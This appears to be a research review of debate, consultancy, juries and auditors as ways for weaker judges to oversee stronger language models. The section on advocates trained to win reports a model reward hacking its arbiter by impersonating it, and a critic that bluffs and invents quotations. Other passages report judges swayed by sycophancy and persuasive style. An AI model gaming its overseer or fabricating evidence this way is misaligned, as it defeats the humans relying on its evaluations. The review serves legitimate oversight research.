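The test of accuracy weights on MNLI is weaker than it looks, because the weights could hardly have changed a verdict. The judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so even four judges at the top of that range would have a combined weight of 2.87, less than the 3.22 of five judges at the bottom. The weights could do little more than settle the 11 ties. This fits Ahn's prediction that weighting achieves little when judges are similar, but it provides little evidence about panels whose members differ widely.

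Kohli cites *From Many Voices to One*, the 2025 workshop version of CARE, and argues that methods like CARE face the same limit because the most correlated pairs of judges came from different companies. This is not a strong objection, because CARE looks for any factor that judges share and does not use company membership. A better reason for doubt is that, without labels, these methods cannot separate quality from a factor that affects every judge in the same way.

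Most of the newer results do not address Kohli's because they measure something else. AGORA and BT-sigma do better than a mean when some judges are less reliable or less consistent than others, but neither removes a bias that all the judges share. SCUR finds some of the panel's errors but does not correct them. Jury-on-Demand can learn from labels which judges to trust, but its score always falls between the lowest and highest scores from the judges it selects, so if they all give 4 when people give 2, its score is also 4.

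CARE is the only one of these methods designed to remove shared errors from the scores, and in its own tests it sometimes appears to do so. But Zhao and colleagues did not calculate how accurate their judges would have been if they were independent, and Kohli did not run CARE on the nine judges' votes, so it is not yet known how much of the gap CARE can close.

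## Advocates before an arbiter when the right answer is known

When the right answer is known, researchers usually test advocacy by assigning that answer to one advocate and a wrong answer to the other. They choose an arbiter that is weaker than the advocates or has less information, like a supervisor of a more capable AI system. The arbiter's accuracy after the debate means little without a baseline.

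### What a debate has to beat

The simplest baseline is the arbiter's accuracy without advice. If an arbiter is right 85% of the time both alone and after a debate, the debate has not improved its accuracy.

In consultancy, one adviser argues for a single answer, and the arbiter can often question it. Comparing debate with this baseline shows whether adding an opponent helps the arbiter more than one capable model does alone. In double consultancy, two advisers argue for opposite answers without reading each other's arguments. The arbiter hears both sides, so if debate does better, the exchange between the advocates must be the reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, credit double consultancy to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where it was the strongest baseline.

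Consultancy experiments usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which makes debate look better by comparison. An arbiter that always believes the adviser is then right 50% of the time, however much the adviser knows. If the adviser instead chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same arbiter would also be right 80% of the time. Debate avoids this problem because one advocate always argues for the right answer.

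In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, played the advocates in debates and the adviser in consultancies. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

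But people were right in 84% of the consultancies in which the adviser defended the true position, and in only 37% of the others. If those rates held, people would be as accurate as they were with debate if the adviser was right 70% of the time, and 79% accurate if it was right 90% of the time. The 37% might be lower in practice, because an adviser that chose its own answers would make its mistakes on harder claims.

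Some researchers therefore let the adviser choose which answer to defend, a setup they call open consultancy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) questions earlier debate experiments' reliance on the arbiter's accuracy and proposes measuring how strongly a protocol rewards truth over deception.

### When only the advocates can read the text

The best-known early results came from reading-comprehension questions about a long text that the arbiter could not see. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make people significantly more accurate. In 2023, however, Michael and colleagues found that arbiters were more accurate after debates than after consultancies in which the adviser was wrong half the time. Debate worked with skilled human debaters but not yet with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues recount that many errors in the consultancies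 with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models also helped when the text was hidden from the arbiter, and that more persuasive debaters made the arbiter more accurate. Persuasive skill had the opposite effect in consultancy because, as Recchia and colleagues explain, arbiters agreed more often with stronger advisers, even when they defended the wrong answer.

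Kenton and colleagues (2024) then used weak models as arbiters on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and when the arbiter could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat the arbiter answering without advice. Elasky and colleagues take this to mean that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence, not from checking arguments better.

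### When the arbiter can see the whole task

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used real disagreements between models instead of assigning sides at random. They gave two pairs of strong models difficult multiple-choice questions from tests of expert knowledge (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam) and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one model of a pair was right. In the debates, each model defended its own answer for up to five turns and could not change it. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were the arbiters.

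Jiang and colleagues also tested their own alternative, disagreement resolution, in which the two models look for the specific point that causes their disagreement and either may adopt the other's answer. The table shows the arbiters' average accuracy alongside the accuracy of the better model in each pair.

| Protocol | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
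| No advice | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate's entire gain, from 19.6% to 49.2%, could have come from narrowing the question to two options. One of the two defended answers was always right, so an arbiter choosing between them at random would score 50%. Double consultancy narrowed the question in the same way and beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of test, arbiter and model pair. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini was right after only about a third of the debates, compared with more than half of the double consultancies, so the debates seem to have misled it.

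Disagreement resolution had the highest average of the four protocols, but the arbiter contributed almost nothing. The two models eventually agreed at least 96% of the time, and the arbiter adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both models settle on a wrong answer, nothing prevents it from becoming the final answer. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honestly trying to find the truth, an assumption that debate was meant to make unnecessary.

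Elasky and colleagues got better results from a critic that was free to agree. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The same model then acted as a critic and decided whether the answer was right. It argued for its position in each role. A weaker arbiter saw the task, the answer and the arguments, and labelled the answer right or wrong. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the model argued for its answer without a critic.

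They measured the labels with macro-F1. The F1 score for "wrong" labels combines the share of those labels that are correct with the share of wrong answers the arbiter catches. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for "right" labels, so an arbiter cannot do well by always choosing the more common label. The last column below shows how often the arbiter worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

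| Strong model | Arbiter | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Arbiter checked: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Qwen 3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

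The first three gains are statistically significant, though a simpler prompt for the arbiter reduced the first to 7.3 points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the arbiter at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the arbiter checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the arbiter, and the arbiter often summarized the critic's opinion without testing it. The two conditions were either both present or both absent in every pairing, so the study cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

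A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online post about these experiments, objected that F1 scores can favour debate even if the arbiters are guessing. If half of the answers are right, an arbiter that accepts 50% of all answers at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random has 0.40. Debate would therefore score higher if consultancy merely made arbiters accept more answers. But in that case, arbiters would accept fewer wrong answers under debate and also reject more right ones. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rejection of right ones stayed roughly the same.

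The same reader called the system "a scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. That description is fair because a critic that is free to agree is in effect giving a second opinion. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opinion. Removing the rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. On the programming problems, adding a second independent adviser did not close the gap between consultancy and debate.

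### People and models judging the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) went back to assigning sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers ran five experiments with a total of 507 people and more than 40 with models as arbiters.

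Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. This is encouraging for debate, but the comparison is uncertain. The groups appear, from the percentages, to have had about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and part of its gain could be a return towards that level.

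The models started from a very different position. The table shows their accuracy without any instructions about what to believe.

| Arbiter | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the models could already recall the facts, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

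Carro and colleagues studied arbiters that began with mistaken views by instructing models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but it made no significant difference for three other commercial models. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if given strong reasons. A model that kept a false belief may therefore have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

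### Several arbiters on one debate

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several arbiters could judge a debate better than one. When they combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people's verdicts raised it to 65.3%, the highest result in the human experiments. Individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added only about one point and confidence weighting about four.

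When groups of people discussed a debate after reading it, their individual accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Their confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy. Judgments with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all judgments.

The experiments with panels of models are harder to interpret. Each panel had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers instructed each copy to hold either the true or the false belief, with one side ahead by one. Half of the panels had a false majority, so a vote would score about 50% if every arbiter kept its assigned belief. Votes after the debate scored 53.8% with three arbiters and 56.3% with seven. These results are weak evidence of how well a panel would do if its members formed their own views.

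Discussion among the copies reduced accuracy when the researchers required a unanimous decision. The accuracy of three-arbiter panels fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because arbiters in the minority changed their verdict 54% of the time and those in the majority only 5%. Without that requirement, minority arbiters with the right answer switched to the majority's verdict somewhat more often than those with the wrong answer, even though the arbiters who were right reported more confidence.

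Seven-member panels that mixed five different models became more accurate after discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate. But the researchers also gave the members of mixed panels different demographic profiles, so the different models may not be the reason for the gain. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels.

### How arbiters go wrong

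An arbiter may simply agree with a capable adviser. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time, then let them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person saw four questions, and the chatbot's initial answer was right on exactly three. On average, people gave that answer a probability of 53% before the conversation and 81% afterwards. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have achieved by copying the chatbot's initial answers.

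Half of these people first read arguments for both possible answers, much as in double consultancy. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger than the others'. Reading both sides seems to have made people more sceptical of the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

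An arbiter may also keep a view it held before the arguments began. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, when people started with the wrong answer and the adviser supported it, they corrected the mistake only 19% of the time. In a debate, people hear the other side, but they also hear arguments for whatever they already believe.

Carro and colleagues saw both effects in Claude Sonnet 4. In consultancy, the adviser persuaded some arbiters in each group, so accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among those instructed to hold a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those instructed to hold a false one. Debate kept a misleading adviser from talking arbiters out of true beliefs, but it also left false beliefs in place. After debate, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% in the first group and fell from 13% to 8% in the second.

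Skilful presentation can also sway an arbiter when the facts do not. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much verdicts depended on which model was arguing. They chose 15 court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, so there was no answer key. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 versions of various models served as arbiters. Since they assigned the sides at random, an advocate that won much more than half of its contests must have argued more persuasively.

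Every arbiter was open to this influence. Averaged over pairs of advocates, the more successful one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the arbiter. An arbiter choosing at random would score about 54% rather than 50%, because the measure counts whichever advocate won more often. When the advocates differed most in skill, the stronger one won 63% to 91% of the time.

Better arguments should sometimes win, so these figures do not show that arbiters were wrong to be persuaded. To separate substance from style, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. In all eight comparisons, these advocates won more often than identical models without the summary. Legal content therefore mattered, but the differences were small and only one was individually significant, so the study leaves much of the stronger advocates' advantage unexplained.

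Resistance to persuasion is not always a good sign either. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was among the arbiters least affected by the advocates' skill, but it apparently could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Reversing the order of the parties changed its verdict in 58% of the cases tested, and its verdict usually changed when it was given only the opposing side's arguments. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversing the order changed 11% of verdicts, and one-sided arguments changed about as many.

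Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. With a large reasoning budget, it reached the opposite verdict in 11% of trials when it saw only a one-sided argument, and in 55% when it first saw its earlier verdict and then received the argument as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user.

### Advocates trained to win

Training can make an arbiter's weaknesses more serious, because a model rewarded for winning learns whatever persuades the arbiter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 study from Google DeepMind, examined this with mathematics problems. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from the verdicts of a weaker arbiter, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers used an answer key only to track results.

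Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the arbiter, which researchers call reward hacking, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. For example, by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers included comments that impersonated the arbiter. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned a higher reward when the arbiter rejected an answer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training directly on the answer key. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued, which was the more important benefit because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

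The critic could also exploit the arbiter. In early trials without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the arbiter by limiting its answers and preventing it from reasoning first, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the other player reply restored accuracy almost to the level the normal arbiter reached without a reply. Adding a reply did not help the normal arbiter.

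Other results on training are mixed. The DeepMind paper describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tests a substitute for training that takes less compute: generating up to 20 answers and keeping the one the arbiter rates highest. This lowered accuracy without a critic and raised it with one, but the test had only ten programming questions.

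### Evidence, ability and checking

The favourable results agree most clearly that debate helped when the advocates could show the arbiter evidence it lacked, such as a passage from a hidden text or a scientific source. Carro and colleagues use this to explain why people gained more from debate than models did on their topics. Assigned advocates are therefore less promising for a developer whose arbiter already has the full task and the relevant facts. They might be more useful if they could search documents or run code that the arbiter could not.

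The studies also suggest that the gap in ability between the arbiter and the debaters can be too small or too large. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no evidence hidden from the arbiter, debate could reduce accuracy if the arbiter was the same model as the debaters or much weaker. Carro and colleagues suggest that their results fit this pattern because Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 gained from the same debates despite being newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so general ability is probably too crude a measure of the gap.

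Elasky and colleagues' comparison of the critic and the arbiter on the same task is more useful because a developer can repeat it. A small set of answers with known labels is enough to test whether the critic detects wrong answers that the arbiter misses. If it doesn't, the critic can do little to improve the arbiter's judgments.

The arbiter must also be able to check the critic's claims. It can confirm that a program fails on a given input or that a puzzle solution breaks a rule, even if it could not have found the error itself. A small model reading two arguments about graduate-level physics may have no way to check them, which would help explain why debate did so poorly in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Their stronger arbiters did about three points better with debate than with disagreement resolution, while the weakest did about six points worse. To look for this problem, a developer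 can read a sample of the arbiter's rationales and see whether it tested the critic's objections or only repeated them.

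## Debating evaluators compared with human preferences

Much of what people ask chatbots to write, such as cover letters, has no answer key, so researchers test evaluators of open-ended answers against human labels. Several of these evaluators use discussion or advocacy, and their developers report closer agreement with people than a single judge achieves.

### ChatEval and its roles

In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had copies of one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, discuss an evaluation, each with its own persona. The researchers tried three speaking orders. In the first, the judges take turns and each reads everything said so far. In the second, they all write at once in each round, so no judge has the advantage of speaking first. The third works like the second, but another model summarizes each round for the judges. The judges need not reach a consensus. The system decides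 comparisons by majority vote and averages scores.

The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each answered by GPT-3.5 and by the small open model Vicuna 13B. Three people compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote became the label. A single GPT-3.5 judge matched 53.8% of the labels, and two GPT-3.5 judges with different personas matched 60.0% after two rounds of discussion. For GPT-4, the figures were 61.3% and 63.8%.

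With only 80 questions, these gains amount to five questions for GPT-3.5 and two for GPT-4. Even if discussion had corrected five of GPT-3.5's verdicts and made no correct ones wrong, a two-sided exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. The results also varied for no clear reason. Three GPT-3.5 judges who took turns for two rounds matched 60.0% of the labels in the comparison of speaking orders and 62.5% in the comparison of group sizes, a difference as large as GPT-4's whole gain.

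When Chan and colleagues gave both GPT-3.5 judges the same generic role, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.8%, the same as a single judge. They concluded that different roles are essential. This is plausible, because identical copies with no randomness in their outputs would probably produce similar arguments, but the evidence is again a difference of five questions. The two formats in which judges spoke simultaneously both scored 55%. Accuracy was highest with three or four roles and fell with five, and extra rounds did not clearly improve it.

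On a second test, judges scored six replies to each of 60 conversations. Discussion raised GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684. The correlation rose most for how natural a reply sounded (0.532 to 0.630) but fell for groundedness (0.774 to 0.722). The paper's headline gain of 0.096 is over G-Eval, an earlier single-judge method, and ChatEval's own single judge already accounted for 0.070 of it.

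Li, Patel and Du's *PRD* (Peer Rank and Discussion, 2023) appeared at about the same time. In it, models rank one another's answers, and pairs of models discuss which of two answers is better. Chan and colleagues point out that *PRD* used different models as judges, which ChatEval did not, but did not compare speaking orders. Later work moved towards giving models roles in an argument. *CourtEval* (2025), which uses a grader, a critic and a defender, reports better results than earlier methods on human-rated summaries and dialogue. However, Ma and colleagues found that ChatEval-style discussion can amplify judges' biases.

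### How D3 reaches a verdict

The most elaborate of these systems is D3, which Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) describe in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, first posted in 2024. They tested it mainly on GPT-4-Turbo. D3 combines advocacy with a panel. Advocates defend the two answers, a judge moderates and scores the debate, and up to five jurors then vote. The jurors are in effect a panel of arbiters that all read the same debate.

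In the 2024 version, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 20 on six criteria: relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, strength of reasoning, and how well its advocate addressed the opponent's points. It also writes about 50 words of feedback for each advocate. The jurors play people of different ages and occupations, including a retired ethics professor, an environmental campaigner and a business owner.

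D3 has two protocols. In MORE, which lasts one round, several advocates defend each answer in parallel, and a model merges their arguments into one stronger defence. In SAMRE, which can last several rounds, each answer has one advocate, which reads the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument before writing again. The debate stops when it reaches a fixed token budget or a check finds that it has converged.

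On MT-Bench, a single judge agreed with the human labels 72.5% of the time, and D3's two protocols reached 85.1% and 86.3%. A gain of 13 or 14 points would be far larger than any panel of independent judges achieved over its best member.

### Where D3's gain comes from

Most of the gain does not require giving the jurors personas. Five jurors without personas reached 81.3% accuracy, 8.8 points above the single judge and about two thirds of the total improvement. With one juror, accuracy was 72.5%, the same as the single-judge baseline.

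The single-juror row provides no evidence that debate helps one arbiter. It seems more likely that the advocates took no part in that test and the row repeats the baseline, since two different procedures would rarely match to a tenth of a point. If the advocates did take part, their arguments did not help the lone juror, and the whole gain came from adding jurors and personas.

Voting alone is unlikely to explain the jump to 81.3%. If five jurors were fully independent and each right 72.5% of the time, their majority would be right 86.8% of the time. But with the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between different models, and the beta distribution used earlier, the majority would be right only 75.8% of the time. The majority would reach 81.3% if the correlation were about 0.13, which is implausibly low if all five jurors are copies of GPT-4-Turbo. So either the debate helped the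 jurors or the baseline was unusually weak.

The 2024 version suggests a weak baseline. It used the same benchmark and some of the same models, and its single judges did much better:

| Model | Single judge | Parallel protocol | Multi-round protocol | Multi-round without jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 82% | 84% | 85% |

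The single GPT-4-Turbo judge in the 2024 version did about as well as the parallel or multi-round protocol in the published version. Harrasse and colleagues may have chosen items or treated ties differently in the two versions, but the baseline changed by 12.5 points, almost as much as the improvement they attribute to D3.

The versions also differ on how the jurors affect accuracy. In the 2024 version, removing them raised accuracy by one or two points for all six models tested, so the gain appeared to come from the advocates and the moderating judge. In the published version's ablation (a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes), adding jurors accounts for most of the gain.

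Some of the 2024 figures are suspiciously high. On MT-Bench, two experts who both picked a winner agreed a little over 80% of the time. If a share m of experts prefers the more popular answer, two of them agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is 80% when m is about 0.89. So even an evaluator that always chose the more popular answer would match at most about 89% of individual votes. An evaluator could reach 92% accuracy if the labels were majority votes or the items were easier than average, but not against individual experts' votes on typical items.

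The single judge's prompt in 2024 was also poor. It described the task as scoring a debate and asked how well each answer addressed its opponent's points, although there were no opponents. It also included "Don't overthink!" and asked for the scores before the explanation. *Challenging SAMRE* (2025) retested the multi-round protocol against a robust and much simpler baseline. It recommends following standard good practice in baselines and being sceptical of papers that compare a new method with a weak baseline.

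Harrasse and colleagues report that D3 costs 4.65 times as much as a single judge, but their table lists 4,650 tokens for D3 and 850 for the judge, a ratio of 5.5. D3's tokens would be enough for five calls to the single judge, so a vote among five calls is the natural baseline at similar token use.

### What D3's theorems assume

Harrasse and colleagues also support D3 with theorems, one of which is that using several advocates per answer widens the expected gap between the two answers' scores. For example, if the answers score 14 and 11 with one advocate each, and merging several advocates' arguments raises the scores to 17 and 12, the gap grows from 3 points to 5. The 2024 proof relies on the assumption that merging always helps the leading answer more, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. If the weaker answer had more room for improvement, the scores might rise to 15 and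 14, and the gap would shrink to 1.

A wider score gap is useful only if the better answer has the higher score. If the judge initially prefers the worse answer, the theorem implies that more advocates will make the mistake look more certain. The gap may also grow because of how the judge is prompted, since one of the 2024 prompts includes an instruction to write feedback that will "lead to more divergent scores in future rounds".

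A second theorem concerns what happens as the debate goes on. The 2024 version scales the gap to lie between 0 and 1 and gives its mean after i rounds as

(α + w) / (α + β + i)

where w is the number of rounds in which the gap grew, and α and β are constants that describe the starting point. If both constants are 1 and the gap grows in all ten of the first ten rounds, the mean is 11/12, or 0.92. If it grows in only five, the mean is 0.5. The proof that the gap approaches 1 assumes that w approaches i, so that almost every round widens the gap. Under that assumption, the gap would approach its maximum even for two equally good answers. The formula also uses the gap's absolute size, so it cannot show which answer is ahead.

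The published version claims, more sensibly, that the gap converges on the true difference in quality and that the chance of ranking the answers wrongly approaches zero. Any such result requires the judge's errors to average out over the rounds, and systematic errors do not. If a judge's preference for length puts the wrong answer ahead in every round, more rounds will only make that lead more stable.

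The 2024 version also states that the parallel protocol needs fewer rounds than the multi-round one, but calls this a theorem in one place and a conjecture in another. Fewer rounds would not necessarily save money, because each round involves more advocates.

The same difficulty affects rules that stop a debate once opinions settle. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds such a rule into a debate among judges. Settled opinions justify stopping to save tokens, but they are weak evidence that the verdict is right.

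In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) tested a stopping rule on questions with answer keys. Groups of three, five or seven models discussed each question for up to five rounds. The rule stops the discussion when the entropy of the models' answers, a measure of how evenly the votes are spread, falls below a threshold that rises with group size. On a question with four options, a group of three must be unanimous, while a group of seven can stop at four votes to three.

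On multiple-choice questions, the rule generally used fewer tokens than stopping at the first majority, and with seven models it was often slightly more accurate. But on questions about legal contracts, a single GPT-5 mini was right 83.4% of the time, while three copies in discussion were right at most 80.6% of the time.

### Questions on which people disagree

On some questions, human opinion is best described as divided. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The questions covered moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific questions, social norms and political controversies. For most of the datasets with human votes, the researchers kept only questions on which at most 70% of people gave the same answer.

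Five models answered the questions directly, then judged short answers defending opposite sides, shown either together or one at a time. Each model also judged three-round debates between two copies of itself. The models could always give a neutral answer or declare a tie. The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 controversial questions from the website ProCon, such as whether a US immigration programme is good for the country.

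| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two answers | Scoring answers separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

Radharapu and colleagues emphasize that debate makes models less neutral than when they answer directly. But a developer choosing an evaluator needs to know whether debate is better than an ordinary comparison by one judge. Debate did better in their data, producing more ties in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. Hearing a full case for each side may make a judge more willing to call a tie, though most verdicts on most datasets still named a winner.

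A judge can name a winner without taking a side on the question itself. The prompts covered qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and the researchers found that judges focused more on reasoning and presentation than on the position defended. A judge could reasonably prefer the better-written case for a policy it considers debatable. But if developers train a chatbot on such verdicts without that context, they may teach it to favour one side of a controversy because that side's sample essay was better.

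Debating evaluators can make this worse by leaving little room for a tie. Five jurors who must each choose one of two answers always produce a majority, and two totals out of 120 points will rarely be equal. If 52 out of 100 people prefer one answer, an evaluator that chooses it counts as right, just as it would if all 100 preferred it. On the questions with known human votes, judges whose verdicts were more consistent matched the division of human opinion less well.

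Neutrality is not always the best response either. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether some questions are open, such as whether Adam and Eve were historical figures. Laws also differ between countries, so a developer may want a definite answer in each one. A useful evaluator would report how divided its jurors were and let the developer decide which questions need a definite answer.

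### Agreement and correctness

The answer most people prefer may be wrong. Suppose one answer in each of 100 pairs is objectively better, and people choose it in 80. Evaluator A chooses the better answer in 85 pairs, and its errors are independent of people's. It agrees with people on about 71 pairs, because both are right on 68 and both are wrong on 3. Evaluator B makes the same 20 mistakes as people and 10 more of its own. It is right on only 70 pairs but agrees with people on 90, so a test against human preferences would rank it far above A.

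Debate could produce this result because advocates try to persuade, and what persuades a model may also persuade a person. If both the model and the person favour a confident, detailed answer that contains an error, an advocate who draws attention to the detail can increase agreement with human labels while making the verdict worse. The personas in ChatEval and D3 raise a related problem, because a business owner persona might help a system predict what people like but gives the model no new knowledge about whether a proof or a program is correct.

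Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, encountered the problem in a different use of debate. They ranked nine chatbots by having them debate one another on 25 topics before a GPT-4 judge. Each pair debated every topic twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time. The ranking put 33 of the 36 pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena. Three students who read 50 of the debates agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81.3% of the time on average.

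Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 for its main reason, it most often named clarity or coherence. Moniri and colleagues warn that weak judges and human voters on Chatbot Arena may both reward whichever model seems most factual. The rankings could therefore match closely partly because the judge and the voters both favor convincing prose. The researchers consider persuasiveness reasonable to measure in everyday conversation, but less suitable for tasks that depend on facts.

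Developers can check for this by adding pairs in which the more polished answer contains a verifiable error. If debate raises agreement with people on ordinary pairs but lowers accuracy on the added pairs, it has made the evaluator better at predicting preferences but worse at recognizing mistakes.

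## Tests of models that audit other judges

Advocates try to influence a verdict before the judge reaches it, while an auditor reviews the verdict afterward. This should make auditors easy to test. A researcher can give the auditor judgments that an answer key marks as right or wrong, then count how many wrong ones it approves and how many right ones it rejects. Studies often count only the wrong judgments that the auditor approves.

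### What happens in an audit

A developer first chooses which judgments to audit. Checking all of them adds at least one model call per item. A random sample takes fewer calls and still gives a fair estimate of how often the auditor objects. The developer can also pick the items most likely to be wrong, such as those on which a panel split, but the error rate among those items is a poor estimate of the rate among the rest.

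The developer then decides what to show the auditor. If the auditor sees only the question and the answers, it has to judge the answers itself, and a flag means only that two judges disagree. If it also sees the verdict and the rationale, it can check the judge's specific claims, but it may be swayed by a fluent rationale. The developer can limit this by asking for the auditor's own verdict before showing it the judge's. According to the survey by Silva and colleagues, some auditors also receive the judge's scoring instructions or several judgments of the same item.

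The auditor's instructions also vary. They may call for one overall score, separate scores for several criteria, or only an answer of "correct" or "wrong". In the results below, this choice can determine whether the auditor flags half of the judgments or almost none.

When an auditor flags a judgment, the system may discard it, reverse it, return it to the judge for revision or send it to a person. Reversal requires the most accurate auditor, since it helps only if more than half of the flagged verdicts are wrong. Audits can also produce training data. In the 2024 training method by Wu and colleagues, a model compares pairs of its own judgments and learns from the better one. Silva and colleagues report that this raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 22.9% to 39.4%. The win rate measures the finished chatbot's performance, so the audits used in training could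 still have been wrong quite often.

### Why approved items need auditing too

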